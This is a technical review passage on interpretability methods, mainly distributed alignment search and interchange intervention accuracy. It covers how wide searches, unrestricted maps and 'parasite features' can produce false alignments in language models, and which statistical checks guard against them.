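Gemma 2 2B is small enough for a full sweep in a working day on one GPU. In a deeper model, guided DAS could skip more layers and reduce the search by a larger factor. Chang and colleagues expect that larger models will require storing activations, processing more swaps at once and approximating the effect signatures. The first stage also becomes harder to check as models grow, because finding out whether it missed a better layer requires the full sweep it was designed to avoid.

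## Wider searches and false alignments

Shortcuts such as PLOT can miss a good alignment. A wider search is less likely to miss one, but it is more likely to find an alignment that scores well without reflecting how the network works. This can happen by luck, or because the swap uses parts of the network in a way that the network never does.

### Untrained networks

When Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), they tested whether it could find false alignments. They trained rotations of the hidden layer in untrained networks, which get the equality questions right half of the time by chance. Each input encoded four objects as 16 numbers. In small networks, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed at chance. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, even though the networks still couldn't do the task.

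The researchers conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". This conclusion holds for the small networks but is too strong for the wide ones. The researchers had expected extra neurons to give DAS more random structure to search through, and the rise in IIA fits that expectation.

Each neuron in an untrained layer computes a random function of the input. With enough neurons, some weighted sum of their activations will roughly indicate whether two objects match, and changing some other combination will push the output toward "true" or "false". A rotation that links that sum to that combination can then control the answer. A wider layer also makes it easier for the rotation to memorize its training pairs. Testing the rotation on new pairs would help distinguish memorization from the first explanation.

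A wide layer doesn't guarantee a false alignment, though. In the random LLaMA network that Wu and colleagues used as a control for Alpaca, the best IIA was only three points above the score from always predicting the most common label.

### How luck grows with the number of candidates

Suppose that no candidate in a sweep carries the variable, so each has a true IIA of 50%, and the researcher scores each one on 200 pairs. A single score will typically be off by about 3.5 points. The researcher reports the best score, however, and that rises with the number of candidates. The table uses the sizes of the Gemma 2 2B searches estimated earlier and assumes that the errors are independent:

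| Candidates | Expected best IIA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 520 | 61% |
| 10,400 | 64% |
| 27 million | 69% |

Neighboring layers hold similar activations, so their errors are probably related, which would make the real effect smaller. Using more pairs also reduces the effect. With 2,000 pairs per candidate, the best of 27 million candidates would score about 56% by chance.

This kind of luck can't produce an IIA near 100%, but it can easily make the wrong layer score a few points higher than the right one. Scoring the highest-scoring layer again on new pairs gives an unbiased estimate of its IIA and takes only 200 more swaps.

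### Directions the network doesn't use

New pairs don't help if an alignment works reliably for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, raised this problem, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes and builds on that work. The false alignment combines two directions. Activations along the first differ between inputs but have no effect on the output. The second direction is dormant, so activations along it don't differ between inputs, but changing them would change the output.

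A network with three hidden values shows how this works. The input $x$ is either −1 or 1, and the network should return its sign:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \quad O = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network uses $h_3$ and ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. With a base of −1 and a source of 1, swapping $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at −1. But DAS could choose the diagonal direction halfway between them. The source and base differ by 2 in $h_1$, so a swap along the diagonal adds 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, with 2 from $h_2$ and −1 from $h_3$, which matches the source's output. The swap also works when the base and source are exchanged, so the diagonal has an IIA of 100%, the same as $h_3$.

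Makelov and colleagues argue that an alignment is unfaithful when it relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 reply, pointing out that a network's real representation of a variable can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore.

The conjunction network from the beginning of this report supports their point. Its output adds the two hidden neurons, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on it. A true first input adds 0.94 to one neuron and 0.34 to the other. This change lies partly along the direction that has no effect, yet swapping it gives the only correct alignment for the first input. A rule against using such directions would have excluded that alignment.

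The use of an ignored direction is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove a mistake. In the three-value network, $h_2$ provides better evidence of a mistake because the diagonal swap sets it to 1 or −1, while it is zero on every real input.

### What an unrestricted map can do

DAS changes coordinates before the swap using only rotations, but researchers can also use other reversible maps. Geiger and colleagues suggested that a non-linear map might suit variables that don't lie in a flat subspace. But Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be aligned with any algorithm.

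A map can create a false alignment by using combinations of coordinates that no real input produces. Suppose it turns each input's activations into two coordinates, the variable's value and a serial number unique to that input. If input 17 has the value "false", its coordinates are (false, 17). Swapping in "true" gives (true, 17), which doesn't belong to any input, so the map can translate that point back into any activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. It can do the same for every other input, as long as different inputs have different activations and the network can produce every predicted answer.

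The resulting IIA is perfect, but the match to the algorithm comes entirely from the map. The same result would be possible for an algorithm unrelated to the network. This makes it harder to interpret the benchmark competition in which non-linear methods scored higher than linear ones on causal variables. The non-linear methods might have found structure that rotations miss, or added some of that structure themselves.

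### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues then found in *Parasite Features* that a map needs very little flexibility to find false alignments. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates inputs by one property to one that controls an unrelated output. The network can use both directions in its normal operation.

The first example is an algorithm that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the gender of the sentence's subject. It predicts "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". English doesn't work this way, so a competent language model shouldn't either. But the model does represent gender, which it needs for pronouns, and it has a direction that controls the verb.

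#### Reading from one direction and writing to another

A swap of one coordinate under any invertible linear map has the form

$$h = h_b + \big(r^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w.$$

The swap reads the difference between source and base along $r$ and adds that multiple of $w$ to the base. The directions $r$ and $w$ are the same for a rotation but can differ for other linear maps. When they differ, the swap can read gender but write mostly to the direction that controls the verb.

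Suppose masculine and feminine subjects are 2 units apart along the gender direction, and the verb changes from singular to plural only after the activations move 6 units along a perpendicular verb direction. A rotation can move them at most 1 unit along the verb direction, half the gender difference, which is too little to change the verb. A linear map can add 4 units along the verb direction for each unit of gender, so the 2-unit gender difference produces a move of 8 units and the verb changes.

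The map must also leave the answer alone when source and base have the same gender. Let $D$ be the smallest gap between the two groups along the gender direction and $s$ the largest difference within a group. Let $M$ be a move along the verb direction that is large enough to change any answer, and $g$ one too small to change any. If the map multiplies gender differences by $\lambda$, it works when

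$$\frac{M}{D} < \lambda < \frac{g}{s}.$$

A suitable $\lambda$ exists if the groups are tight and far apart. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under this condition, an invertible linear map produces the false alignment. They prove a similar result for rotations, but the conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

The proof applies only to networks that already give the algorithm's answers without any intervention. Perfect IIA requires this because the base and source can be the same input. The gender example doesn't meet this condition, since language models don't use plural verbs for women. For pairs with the same gender, Sutter and colleagues trained the map to leave the verb as it was, so the example shows that the map can control the verb, but not that the whole algorithm fits the model.

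#### From gender to the carry in addition

Sutter and colleagues used a map that rotates the activations and then stretches the first two coordinates along adjustable axes. This adds only three numbers to DAS, an angle and two amounts of stretching.

At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, swapping gender with this map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form. With an ordinary rotation, the factor was about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, it was about 12 for both. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations found parasite features there, but the result gives little reason to assume that standard DAS is safe.

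Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, so another test used one that researchers have proposed. It adds two-digit numbers using a carry, so removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Standard DAS had reached an IIA of only 65% on the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B. With the three extra numbers, IIA was at least 96.6%.

Three further tests suggest that this alignment is a parasite too:

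- Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map to change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version scored at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm adds 7 when there is a carry, so a high score for adding 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses this representation of the carry.
- They moved prompts to points all over the plane of the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. When they repeated this for real agreement between subject and verb, the singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces their own verb form.
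- They removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. Nearly half of all pairs of digits produce a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if Llama relied on that plane.

The removal test is the least conclusive of the three because, as Sutter and colleagues note, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They don't claim that Llama has no carry variable, because it might store one in a non-linear form. They propose no method that avoids parasite features automatically. They advise researchers to keep using flexible maps when rotations fail, but to check each apparent success with tests like these.

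### Several correct alignments for one network

An alignment that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues call two explanations of the same behavior incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They used networks small enough to test every group of neurons.

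One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and each reached an IIA of 100% at several locations. Two true/false inputs give only sixteen pairs of base and source, so a perfect score is easier to get than in a language model. But the experiment tested all sixteen, so testing more pairs of the same kind couldn't have ruled out any of the alternatives.

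The earlier network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" with two copies of the same sum has four hidden values, which form 15 possible groups. Two of these groups, $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and $\{h_1, h_4\}$, give perfect IIA for the first input. If we allow directions as well as neurons, we can replace $h_3$ in $\{h_1, h_3\}$ with any direction within 15 degrees of it in the plane of $h_3$ and $h_4$, and IIA is still 100%. The same network then has infinitely many perfect alignments for that input instead of two.

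Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to predict the network's behavior or help people control it, so any of these alignments will do. It matters more for finding out which values the network actually relies on.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model implements an algorithm. They test whether two models share an algorithm without specifying what it is. They alter parts of each model that don't affect the task, then check whether they can still tell the models apart by how similar their activations are. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, models from the same family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, compared with 0.13 across families.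 If a small model shares its algorithm with a large one, researchers could run the resource-intensive search in the small one. But the method requires knowing which parts don't affect the task, and Sun and Toneva took that information from earlier studies of the same models.

### What the checks cost

Testing on held-out pairs takes the least compute of the checks because it needs no training. Geiger and colleagues set aside 19,200 pairs for the equality network and 1,920 for BERT. This test detects memorization but not parasite features. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a map to make the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called the review positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, the map still made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other.

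Reporting separate scores for pairs that should change the answer and pairs that shouldn't also takes little computation. For the neuron $H_1$ in the conjunction network, the IIA of 94% splits into 100% on pairs where the answer should stay the same and 75% on pairs where it should change. The 75% shows the problem much more clearly. However, each score needs enough pairs of its own, so measuring both precisely can double the number of swaps.

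Random-network controls require new rotations. Repeating all 520 Gemma 2 2B candidates in an untrained copy would add about 8.5 hours, while repeating only the winner for each variable would add about two minutes. The full version is fairer because the best of 520 candidates is more likely to score well by chance than a single candidate. Neither version would detect a parasite feature that depends on something the network learned, such as its representation of gender. HyperDAS's safeguards against adding information have a similar purpose to these controls, but they apply to that method's own shortcuts.

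A better check for false alignments is to train the same map on an absurd algorithm, such as one that adds 7 instead of 1 for a carry. Each map for the carry took 95 minutes to train at one layer, so training the nine alternatives took about 14 hours. A researcher could test only one or two absurd algorithms at the best-scoring site, but would still have to think of them.

#### Guarantees for the score

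A researcher who scores many candidates can correct for luck by demanding more evidence for each. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an average over a stated population of inputs and swaps, and gives limits on how far the measured score can be from it. To know the IIA of all $K$ candidates to within $\varepsilon$, with a total chance of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to test each on

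$$n = \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random pairs. For a margin of five points and a 5% chance of error, one candidate needs 738 pairs. With 520 candidates, each needs 1,989, and with 27 million, each needs 4,161. The number per candidate grows slowly, but the last search would still take about 113 billion swaps. It takes much less computation to choose the winner on one set of pairs and test only that winner on a new set, which needs 738 swaps however large the search was.

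This formula requires the researcher to fix the number of pairs in advance. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good will overestimate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid however often the researcher checks the score. One version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true score. Bets against the correct value are unlikely ever to make much money, so the researcher can rule out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting stake by 20 (for a 5% chance of error).

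Betting needs far fewer tests when the results vary little. Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a version that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The betting method took 64 tests to establish that the two agreed on at least 90% of swaps, while a simpler sequence took 1,141. Those swaps replaced each neuron with a probability of 10%, and the measured agreement was 99%. At a probability of 50%, agreement fell to 69%, so a guaranteed score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how the swaps were chosen.

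Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. If they test one kind of swap three times as often as it occurs in the stated population, each result counts for a third as much. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but concentrating on likely failures didn't reduce the number of tests in these experiments. Confirming the 90% agreement took 131 tests instead of 64. Even showing that a worse compressed network was below 70% took a median of 118 tests when the sampling adapted to earlier failures, versus 88 with ordinary random sampling.

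These guarantees apply to the score, and Asiaee says they can't show whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. The map that adds 7 to a sum when there is a carry would easily get a guarantee of at least 90%.
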